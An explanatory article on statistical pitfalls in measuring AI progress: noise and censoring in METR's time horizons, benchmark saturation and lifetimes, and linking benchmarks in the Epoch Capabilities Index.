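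Poor motivation is another possible cause. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has played down its data on human success rates because participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post argues for using the data anyway, and compares AIs with the human success rate at each task length instead of a fixed 50% or 80%. By that standard, it forecasts that AIs will reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. But if people failed long tasks because the pay wasn't worth it, that standard is too low. Censoring is less affected by poor motivation, because when an unmotivated contractor stops after three hours, it records only that the task would have taken them longer than that.

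### How much the failures matter

ErnestScribbler estimated the effect in the reanalysis of 29 November 2026. The reanalysis allowed for failed attempts, the uncertainty of averaging over a few people, and rough estimates for tasks nobody completed.

Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which is compatible with the doubling time changing by less than 10%. Even if the horizon rose by 28% for the oldest AI and 47% for the newest, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling. Over 24 months with six doublings, that would shorten the doubling time from 4 months to 3.9.

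The confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, had treated human times as known because its author lacked the raw data. It warned that this made its intervals too narrow, which "could be a big deal". The 14% widening suggests that the problem is modest for individual horizons, although the two analyses use different statistical models.

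ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Suppose the people who were timed on tasks near the newest AI's horizon were 1.5 times as fast as those who were timed on tasks near the oldest AI's. Holding skill constant would then make the newest horizon 1.5 times as long and shorten a measured doubling time of 4 months to 3.6.

Counting failures would not correct this, because stronger people also fail less often. An analyst would need to know who attempted which task. They could then estimate each person's speed and each task's length together, much as item response theory estimates ability and difficulty together. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

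### Noise in task lengths

Even without any systematic error, the listed lengths are imprecise. Barry estimated in a March 2026 note that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging the times of several people who succeeded reduces the error, and with four successes, 80% of the averages would be within a factor of about 1.6. Most of the longest tasks have only a researcher's estimate, so their lengths are the least certain.

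*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data list a time of 18 hours for the easy version of one task and 10 hours for the hard version. If the hard version really takes 1.5 times as long, independent errors of the size Barry found would put the two estimates in the wrong order 39% of the time.

The true errors may be larger than Barry's figure. He could check the estimates only for tasks that a human had completed, and the lengths of tasks that nobody has completed are probably harder to guess.

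Noise in estimates of task length inflates the horizons of the strongest AIs most, partly because the longest estimates tend to be too high. Suppose a suite has 60 tasks that really take four hours, 12 that take 16 hours, and none that take longer. At each length, a third of the estimates are correct, a third are four times too short, and a third are four times too long. The suite then lists 24 tasks at 16 hours, but 20 of them really take four. An AI with a four-hour horizon and b = 1 solves half of the four-hour tasks and a fifth of the 16-hour ones, so it succeeds on 45% of the tasks listed at 16 hours. It would succeed on only 20% if they all really took 16 hours.

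In the middle of a suite's range of task lengths, longer tasks with underestimated times offset some of this error. That can't happen at the top of the range, because the suite has no tasks longer than those.

Noise also flattens the success curve, because it mixes easier and harder tasks at each listed length. The fitted curve still roughly matches the AI's success rate in the middle of the data, so most of the error appears at the ends. Suppose the typical task takes 30 minutes and an AI has a true 50% horizon of 8 hours with b = 1. If noise makes the curve a tenth shallower but leaves the success rate at 30 minutes unchanged, the measured horizon rises to 10.9 hours. An AI with a 30-minute horizon would be unaffected. METR's old penalty on steep curves distorted horizons in a similar way.

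This may be why METR saw no problem earlier. Kwa writes that adding independent noise to the human times barely changed the original 2025 results. At that time, the best AI had a time horizon of about an hour, well short of the longest tasks.

### Capping lengths and extrapolating to zero noise

Nobody knows the true task lengths, so Barry tried two indirect ways to measure the effect of noise. The simpler one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10 to 15%, while older AIs' horizons and the 80% horizons changed less.

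Even with the cap, some of the 50% horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that greatly overestimated long tasks don't explain the long horizons. But the cap is a crude test, because it shortens tasks that really take 20 hours and doesn't correct a two-hour task that METR lists at six.

Barry's other method was simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX. It adds more noise to the data, measures what that does to the horizon, and then projects the relationship back to the point where there would be no noise. Barry created 200 noisier datasets at each of several noise levels, refitted the success curves, and described the results with

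horizon with added noise = published horizon × exp(kλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise, as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and k measures how sensitive the horizon is to added noise. λ is 0 for the published data and would be −1 for noise-free data. For Opus 4.6, the fit implies that adding as much noise as the data already contain lengthens the 50% horizon by about 56% on average. Removing the existing noise would therefore shorten the horizon by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

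Barry repeated this with several success curves, including the Weibull curve, which statisticians often use for survival times. The table shows the corrected estimates for Opus 4.6, with the change from the uncorrected estimates in brackets.

| Success curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks only | 80% horizon, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each AI | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) |
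| Logistic, one slope for all AIs | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) |

When all AIs share one slope, the correction makes little difference, and the result is close to the corrected one with separate slopes. This suggests that noise inflates Opus 4.6's horizon mainly by flattening its own curve. Fitting a shared slope would avoid most of the problem without simulation.

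The correction is very uncertain. When Barry added as much noise as the data already contain, 95% of the simulated horizons fell between no change and a 150% increase. Projecting backwards gives a reduction of between zero and 60%. Barry roughly estimates a 30% reduction overall for the best AIs, but he warns against relying on that figure.

The correction made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of AIs released before Opus 4.5 (November 2025), so the noise affects the measured growth rate as well as the level. If five AIs came out six months apart with a true doubling time of 4 months, and noise inflated only the newest one's horizon by as much as SIMEX suggests for Opus 4.6, the measured doubling time would be 3.7 months.

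Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect on recent horizons. Applying both corrections to Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, first raising it by 28 to 47% and then cutting the result by 36%, gives 10 to 11 hours. This estimate is rough because the corrections come from different analyses and may interact, but it suggests METR's published figure is closer to the truth than either correction alone would imply.

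### Long tasks and the acceleration of 2025

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human times. METR's researchers estimate those times instead. Independent errors in the estimates partly cancel out across tasks, but if the researchers systematically overestimate or underestimate, the errors don't cancel, and METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

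A fairly small error shared by the listed times of longer tasks would be enough to explain the recent acceleration in measured AI progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes. Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is 2.3 doublings, or one every 3.9 months, compared with one about every seven months in METR's long-run trend. If the tasks that determine Opus 4.5's horizon really take half as long as METR lists, and the listed times for one-hour tasks are correct, there were only 1.3 doublings, or one every 7.0 months. If those longer tasks take twice as long as listed, the doubling time is 2.7 months.

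Two AIs are a weak basis for a trend, and METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR calculates this interval as if the listed task lengths were correct, so it leaves out any error those lengths share.

METR could check for a shared error by having people attempt some of the long tasks that now have only estimated times. With Barry's figures for the noise, one successful attempt at each of about 14 tasks would be enough to distinguish a twofold bias from no bias. The comparison would have to include failed attempts as lower bounds on how long the tasks take. Otherwise the measured times would be too short, and accurate estimates would look like overestimates.

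## When AIs solve nearly every task in a test

METR's suite couldn't measure the horizon of an AI that solves nearly all of its tasks, even if METR knew the true length of every task. A perfect score shows that the AI's horizon is long but not how long, so the horizon is censored in the statistical sense.

Suppose an AI passes all five of a suite's 16-hour tasks. With b = 1 and independent tasks, an AI with a 20-hour horizon would pass all five about 5% of the time, one with a 40-hour horizon 19% of the time, and one with a 200-hour horizon 68% of the time. The probability keeps rising with the assumed horizon, so there is no finite best estimate of the AI's horizon. The results make only horizons below about 20 hours unlikely. Five is realistic, because The Decoder reports that only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

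An analyst estimating a growth rate has to decide how to handle an AI that solves nearly every task. They can record the longest horizon the suite can measure, leave the AI out, extrapolate its success curve, or enter only a lower bound.

### Recording the ceiling or leaving the AI out

Suppose five AIs come out four months apart with true horizons of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, so the horizon doubles every 4 months. If the suite can't measure beyond 16 hours and the analyst records 16 for the last AI, the fitted line rises by 0.2 doublings a month instead of 0.25, and the estimated doubling time becomes 5 months. The error grows as more AIs exceed the limit. If two more reach 64 and 128 hours at the same pace and the analyst records 16 for both, the estimate becomes 8 months, although progress hasn't slowed.

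Benchmarks that report plain percentages cap every AI's score at 100%, and errors in the questions can lower that limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, but GPT-4.1 reached only 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so an AI can't legitimately score much above 93%.

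Leaving out the last of the five AIs works in this example because the other four lie exactly on the true line. But real measurements are noisy, and a rule that leaves out AIs with high measured horizons mostly removes those that were lucky.

Suppose the suite can measure up to 24 hours, and the choice of tasks makes the last AI's 32-hour horizon look either half or twice as long, with equal probability. If it looks like 16 hours, the AI stays in the data and the doubling time is 5 months. If it looks like 64 hours, the analyst leaves it out and the other four AIs give 4 months. The low measurement slows the measured trend, and the high one can't offset it because it is excluded. Deciding in advance to use only the first four AIs would have given 4 months in both cases.

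A censored regression keeps the AI in the data and treats the limit as a lower bound on its horizon. Analysts can treat a failed human attempt in the same way, as a lower bound on a task's length. The table compares the treatments. For the censored regression, it assumes that horizons scatter around the line with a standard deviation of one doubling.

| Treatment of a horizon above 24 hours | Doubling time if the last AI measures 16 hours | If it measures 64 hours | From the average growth rate |
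|---|---|---|---|
| Record 24 hours | 5.0 months | 4.4 months | 4.7 months |
| Leave the AI out | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Enter "above 24 hours" | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Use the full measurement (no ceiling) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The censored regression comes closest to the truth and avoids most of the false slowdown. But a lower bound gives little information about recent growth, so the method relies on the earlier AIs for the growth rate and can easily miss a real acceleration. If the last AI's full measurement were 500 hours, the analyst would still enter "above 24 hours" and get a doubling time of 3.4 months instead of 2.2.

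### Extrapolating the success curve

METR's usual method gives a horizon even when the suite has few or no tasks of that length, because a fitted success curve eventually falls to 50%. If an AI passes a share p of eight-hour tasks, its horizon in hours is

h = 8 × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

If an AI passes 60% of these tasks, its horizon is 12 hours with a slope of b = 1 and 16 hours with b = 0.6. If it passes 90%, the same slopes give 72 hours and about 310 hours. The closer an AI gets to solving every task, the more its horizon depends on the slope, which the analyst has to estimate mostly from shorter tasks.

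Chance errors also become lopsided. With b = 1, passing eight of ten eight-hour tasks gives a horizon of 32 hours. One fewer pass lowers it to 19 hours, while one more raises it to 72. If the two errors are equally likely, they raise the estimate on average, even on a log scale. Extrapolation can therefore exaggerate the horizons of the newest AIs and make the trend too steep.

METR's intervals used to extend by a factor of about two in each direction, but they widened as AIs began to solve nearly every task in the suite. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which extends by a factor of 2.3 downwards and 5.5 upwards.

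### The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably, leaving only five that it never solved.

METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on February 20, 2026. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that he thought the model's estimated horizon was 14 and a half hours, and that adding or removing a single task might have changed it to 8 or 20 hours. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Adding or removing one task could therefore have made the horizon appear to double every 3.4 months or every 1.2 months.

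On March 3 METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had been penalizing steep curves. The procedure should have maximized the log-likelihood of the results, but it had maximized

10 × log-likelihood − b²

METR replaced the 10 with 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the formula but makes it negligible. The estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 12 hours, 17% below the figure Becker remembered. The interval Cotra reported on March 5 is for this corrected estimate.

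In METR's March 20 note, Barry tested how much the corrected estimate depended on other choices. The table includes two figures for a shared slope, back-calculated from his noise-corrected results.

| Date in 2026 | Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| February 20 | First estimate | About 14.5 hours |
| March 3 | Penalty effectively removed | About 12 hours |
| March 20 | Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
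| March 20 | One slope for all AIs | About 8.4 hours |
| March 20 | Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| March 20 | Private tasks only, one slope for all AIs | About 5.8 hours |

A better record on short tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 9 because its failures on those tasks had made the original curve too shallow. The curve's poor fit to somewhat longer tasks shows this. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 94% of its attempts at tasks of between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, but a curve with METR's 50% and 80% horizons predicts only 86% at about 32 minutes, near the middle of that range.

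After Barry changed the failures to successes, the curve could be steeper. A curve that passes through 94% at 32 minutes and 50% at 9 hours has a slope close to 1 and an 80% horizon of 2.2 hours. This matches Barry's refit, in which the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours.

If the test had included enough tasks that the AI usually failed, a few failures on easy tasks would have had much less influence on where the curve crossed 50%. That is probably why no other AI's 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

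The 40% drop on private tasks has a similar cause. The five RE-Bench tasks behind it made up about a sixth of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In a suite with hundreds of long tasks, five unusually good results would barely change the overall result.

Barry also tried 11 alternatives to METR's fit. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, because even people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Another uses a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than a logistic curve and so assigns a higher probability to failures on easy tasks. Two minimize squared errors, which gives these failures less weight. Four don't require a particular curve, and the simplest of these averages the success rate on all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

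The reasonable methods' estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for its 50% horizon and about 2 for its 80% horizon. Most gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's method, by up to 35%. Methods with a shared slope best predicted results on left-out task families, but several others, including METR's, did about equally well as one another. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one estimate over another, except that they support using a shared slope.

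Nguyen and Fithian found less disagreement. Their three success curves nearly coincide for the strongest AIs, even though two allow a nonlinear relationship between human time and difficulty. But all three use a shared slope, so their agreement doesn't support the 12-hour estimate, which comes from a separate slope for Opus 4.6.

Most of Barry's changes lowered the estimate, but that doesn't prove the AI's true horizon was below 12 hours. He could only reanalyse results from the tasks METR already had, and counting people's failed attempts would raise the estimate. Cotra notes that AI agents had by then built a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Both projects had unusually precise specifications, so they can't be used to estimate a horizon for METR's kind of task, but they make it hard to believe that AI ability has a low limit.

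### The warning about horizons above 16 hours

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The limit is well below the length of the suite's longest tasks because few tasks take 16 hours or more. METR said that Mythos Preview's result was "at the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", and it does not give precise estimates beyond the limit.

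Critics argued in April that METR had the money to add tasks of between 16 hours and five days, and should already have done so. METR knew by then that it needed more long tasks. In January it reported raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and in a February progress report METR (2026) said it had to build more because most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less.

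A METR employee replied to the critics that money was not the only obstacle. METR and Epoch AI had built MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks, but the tasks turned out to be less representative of those in the existing suite, and AIs had partly saturated the set before it was finished.

Timing people on long tasks is also difficult. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and twenty would cost at least $160,000. A well-funded organization could probably afford that. Lee thinks the bigger problem is finding experienced programmers who can spend several weeks on a test, since many would have to leave their jobs.

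The critics were right that the suite lacked long tasks. In December 2025, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 already exceeded 20 hours, and METR said it didn't have enough long tasks to estimate that limit reliably. But tasks added quickly might have measured something different from the old ones.

Until a suite has enough long tasks, extrapolation also depends on difficulty continuing to rise with the time humans need, as it did for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why this should hold beyond 30 hours. Among longer tasks, difficulty could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise unusually steeply.

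Cotra gives a reason to expect AIs' success rates to fall more slowly with task length once tasks are long enough. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but people can often split a month-long software project into smaller jobs and work on them in parallel. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much larger projects. She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. Extrapolation could underestimate the horizons of the strongest AIs if she is broadly right, but overestimate them if long projects make new demands, such as remembering the reasons for decisions made weeks earlier.

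Extrapolations can differ widely, as two outside estimates of Mythos Preview's horizon show. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours from the relationship between METR's horizons and the AIs' combined scores on other tests. This relationship accounted for 97.7% of the variation in horizons among 14 recent AIs. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and estimated 87 hours.

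That analysis also cites Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. These tasks fall in the range that METR's suite doesn't cover, but three are far too few to tell a 40-hour horizon from an 87-hour one.

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, METR's horizons doubled every 1.9 months. Mythos Preview came about two months after Opus 4.6. If an analyst recorded its horizon at the 16-hour limit, the doubling time would appear to lengthen to 4.8 months. If the analyst used the 87-hour extrapolation instead, the doubling time would appear to shorten to about three weeks. Progress could have slowed down or sped up, since the test shows only that the horizon is at least 16 hours.

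## Retiring benchmarks and linking their replacements

Researchers usually stop reporting a saturated test and switch to a harder one, so any record of AI progress longer than a few years has to combine several tests. The trend it shows depends partly on which tests researchers keep and how they join the old scores to the new ones.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar and colleagues checked 60 text-based benchmarks for saturation. Their index, which takes the best score so far as the ceiling, depends on the gap between that score and the fifth best:

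R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the top five AIs are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the noise, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high, which requires a gap smaller than 0.6 standard errors. 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the noise. A standard error normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of questions would look extremely precise. They therefore replace the number of questions with its square root, so a 400-question benchmark counts as having 20. If the top five scores on that benchmark run from 86% to 90%, its index is 0.86. With all 400 questions counted, the index would be 0.05. The ranking of the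 benchmarks depends much less on this adjustment. Removing it gave a similar order (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those released in the past two years. This difference is not statistically significant by itself, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error and therefore a larger R in the formula.

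Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. One example was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but such examples go out of date quickly. By November 2026, the best score on its first version was 98.5%, according to the website Globaia.

Keeping test data private made no detectable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so this is weak evidence about whether privacy helps. Even if privacy halved the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, there would be a 26% chance that at least two of the four were saturated, and private benchmarks would then look no better than public ones.

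The study's inclusion rules also affect its results. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by AI developers and kept only those that appeared in at least five. They then added highly cited benchmarks from the research literature and some others to fill gaps. Every benchmark also needed a reasonably current leaderboard with several AIs on it. These rules can exclude a benchmark that AIs saturated within a year, because it may never have appeared in five reports, and one that everybody has abandoned, because it no longer has a current leaderboard.

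To see how large the effect could be, suppose that 80 of 100 old benchmarks are saturated. If only 30% of those still have a current leaderboard, but all 20 unsaturated ones do, the sample contains 24 saturated benchmarks and 20 unsaturated ones. The saturated share of the sample is then 55%, the same as in the real sample of older benchmarks, although 80% of the original 100 are saturated. Nobody has measured how often saturated and unsaturated benchmarks actually keep a current leaderboard. The rules may also leave out benchmarks that developers ignored because every AI failed them, which would make saturation look too common.

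### How long benchmarks last

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The typical time to saturation is hard to calculate while some benchmarks are still unsaturated, though people often take short times as a sign of rapid progress.

Suppose ten benchmarks come out together. Six saturate after 12, 18, 24, 24, 30 and 36 months, and the other four have not saturated at 36 months. The median for the six is 24 months, but only four of the ten had saturated by then, so the median for all ten is longer.

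The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival times, keeps the other four. For each month in which a benchmark saturates, it multiplies the share still unsaturated by the fraction of remaining benchmarks that did not saturate that month.

| Month | Unsaturated until then | Saturate | Share still unsaturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 18 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 24 | 8 | 2 | 60% |
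| 30 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 36 | 5 | 1 | 40% |

The share first reaches 50% at 30 months, which is the estimated median life.

Simple counting would give the same answer here, because all ten benchmarks have the same release date. The method is more useful when some are newer. If two of the four unsaturated benchmarks came out only 20 months ago, they count as unsaturated at 12 and 18 months and then leave the calculation. The share still unsaturated falls to 53% at 24 months and 40% at 30 months, so the median is still 30 months.

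Ignoring the unsaturated benchmarks can also make saturation appear to speed up when it hasn't. If a benchmark released 18 months ago has saturated, it took at most 18 months. If a newer group of ten follows the same pattern as the first, only two will have saturated after 18 months, and their median time to saturation will be 15 months. Comparing this with the older group's median of 24 months would wrongly suggest that benchmarks now saturate much faster.

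The opposite bias appears when researchers sample only benchmarks still in use. Suppose builders release equal numbers of two kinds of benchmark, one that lasts 12 months and one that lasts 36. The average life of all benchmarks released is 24 months. But on any given day, three quarters of the benchmarks in use are the 36-month kind, because each stays in use three times as long. The average life of those in use is 30 months. The requirement for a current leaderboard can favour durable benchmarks in the same way. An analyst can correct for this by counting each benchmark only from the age at which it entered the sample.

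Kaplan-Meier assumes that benchmarks people stop following are as likely to saturate as those they continue to follow. This assumption fails if developers stop reporting a benchmark because their AIs have nearly mastered it. The method also treats saturation as permanent, but by Akhtar and colleagues' measure, a benchmark can stop being saturated when a new AI takes a clear lead over four others that had been tied.

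### Benchmarks in the middle of their climb

Charts of AI progress tend to leave out both saturated benchmarks and those that no AI can do yet, and the remaining benchmarks show the largest gains. If an AI's chance of success follows a logistic curve, a small improvement in ability raises its score p in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a score of 50% but 0.0475 at 5% or 95%, so the same improvement adds about five times as many points at 50%.

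The table shows what happens on five benchmarks when an AI's log-odds of success rise by 1 on each.

| Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The average gain is 7 points, but a chart limited to the benchmark in mid-climb shows 23.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In Globaia's collection, the best score rose from 31% to 83% on SWE-bench Verified and from 3% to 27% on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains are 52 and 24 points, but they are almost equal in log-odds, at 2.4 and 2.5. Globaia also reports that the best scores on four tests of AI agents rose from 1–20% to 66–93%. This is strong evidence of progress on those four tests, but it doesn't show that such gains are typical, because anyone who picks benchmarks where scores have just crossed the middle of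 the scale will find gains of this size.

Choosing benchmarks by difficulty distorts measured progress less if the analyst converts scores into estimates of ability, which requires putting benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Similarly, choosing tasks by length causes little distortion in a time horizon when the success curve has the right shape.

### Joining an old test to a new one

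Retiring tests without linking them to their replacements can end a series. Globaia tracked progress with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until November 2026, but its version 5 rescored only the newest AIs, so the index could no longer show progress since 2023. Globaia switched to an index from Epoch AI that links its benchmarks.

The simplest way to link an old test to its replacement is through an AI that has taken both. Suppose AI X scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, while a later AI, Y, takes only the new test and scores 60%. If both tests have equally steep success curves, Y's log-odds of success are 1.25 higher than X's on either test. Y can therefore be placed on the old test's scale, where it would score about 97%.

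Every later AI's place now depends on X's two scores. If X had seen some of the old questions during training and would otherwise have scored 80%, Y should be at 93%, not 97%. Y and all other AIs that took only the new test are then 0.8 too high in log-odds. Growth measured within the new test is still correct, but growth from the old test to the new one appears faster than it was.

A similar error arises if the builders screened the new test against X and kept the questions X failed. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate questions, screening divided the AI's odds of success by 3.75. If that AI were the only link, later AIs with unrelated strengths would be rated 1.3 log-odds too high. Using many AIs as links reduces the error, especially if the builders didn't use them for screening.

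Builders can instead carry some of the old tasks over into the new test. They can then use the shared tasks to compare an AI that took the old test with one that took the new test. This works only if those tasks stay equally hard. If their solutions have since become public and newer AIs have learned them, measured growth between the two tests is again too fast. METR has a version of this problem when it draws one trend line through results from several task suites.

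Errors accumulate when a series has several links. Suppose each replacement test covers a rise of 1.5 in log-odds and each link has a typical random error of 0.3. After one link, the error is 20% of the measured growth. After four links, the errors partly cancel, so the typical total error is 0.6 (0.3 × √4), or 10% of the total rise of 6. The newest AI's place on the scale is therefore less certain than after one link, but the average growth rate is more certain.

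Errors in the same direction don't cancel. If builders always screen new tests against the current AIs, and this makes every new test look 0.3 too hard, measured growth is 20% too fast no matter how many tests are in the chain.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index links dozens of benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their formula resembles item response theory, but uses each AI's overall score on a benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions:

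expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. An AI whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, without using release dates, by choosing the values that best reproduced the observed scores.

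Their data had 1,324 scores for 179 AIs on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. To make sure the benchmarks overlapped enough, they left out AIs with scores on three or fewer of them.

The formula depends only on differences in capability, so someone has to choose the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new data change the estimated distance between those two models, every other distance in points changes too. This affects growth in points per year, but not the ratio of growth rates in two periods, which is the measure of acceleration.

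Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. An AI needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates AIs of similar capability better, but it also saturates sooner.

### Saturated and very hard benchmarks in the index

The index can keep a benchmark after AIs have saturated it. Near-perfect scores are a poor measure of the newest AIs' abilities, but the old benchmark still separates older AIs and links them to newer ones. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch AI generally looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it added older ones, with scores from developers' reports, to widen the range.

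In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives saturated benchmarks more influence. Ho and colleagues' fit assumed equal noise at every score, so a 95% score carried only about 4% as much information about capability as a 50% score. The new version assumes less noise near 0% and 100%, which raises that figure to roughly 20%. This makes sense if the questions are sound, but the formula has no parameter for a ceiling below 100%, such as the one that faulty questions impose on MMLU. Points lost to such a ceiling therefore count as evidence of limited capability, which would make recent progress look too slow.

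Very hard benchmarks cause the opposite problem. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones, because few AIs had done well on them. When the AIs that link a new benchmark to older ones score very low on it, the difference between scoring 1% and 2% changes the estimated difficulty by about 3 index points if the benchmark is as steep as ARC-AGI, and by about 9 if it is as shallow as WeirdML. The capability estimate for the first AI to score 50% could then be several points too high. The estimates should improve as more AIs score near the middle of the benchmark's range, provided they also have informative scores on other benchmarks.

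Because Epoch AI fits all the data together, a new benchmark can change the scores of old AIs that never took it. So a published trend may change even in the years it already covered.

The current version includes an AI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. This rule avoids estimates based only on near-perfect or near-zero scores. But if AIs saturated most of the benchmarks before Epoch AI added new ones, it would exclude the strongest AIs first. The effect would be much like leaving out AIs whose time horizons are too long to measure.

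### What the index averages together

A single capability score can't show that an AI is strong in one field and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that recent Claude AIs did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where AIs work out a location from images. Google's Gemini AIs did roughly the reverse. Adding more programming benchmarks would therefore raise Claude's scores relative to Gemini's, even if every benchmark were accurate.

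If builders split one benchmark into two equally difficult halves, it counts about twice as much, even though the questions and answers are the same. Using results on individual questions would avoid this, but many builders don't publish them.

Developers also choose which scores to report, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may pick flattering ones. It reduces this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. A constant bias would mostly cancel out, because it would make the benchmarks look easier. The bias could change the measured growth rate if developers became more selective over time, or if Epoch AI relied on their reports more for some years than for others.

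Despite these problems, the index agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The capability of the best AIs rose by 0.55 of the original units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Their formula converts this to a horizon doubling time of about 4 months (range 3.4 to 5). The agreement is only partly independent evidence, since both measures rely heavily on work that programs can score.

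### Has progress on the index accelerated?

Ho and colleagues looked for an acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best AIs over time. The lines fit the data best when they met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast.

They also tested the procedure on simulated data. At a realistic level of noise, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this false-positive rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the procedure never missed a real acceleration, a detection would raise the odds that one had occurred only 2.6-fold. The result from the real data also fell just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues had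 used, which makes the 2024 finding fairly weak evidence on its own.

Later data have strengthened it. Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted results that were not used to fit it. For the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests alike, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning AIs and one for the rest. Reasoning AIs, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning AIs had gained 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning AIs.

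The size of the speed-up is less certain, partly because the early scores are imprecise. In the same data, the original GPT-4 scores 126, with a 90% interval of 121 to 130. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later, is fixed at 130. Growth between the two was about 3 points a year, but the interval allows anything from zero to 7. This uncertainty carries over to any ratio of new growth to old growth.

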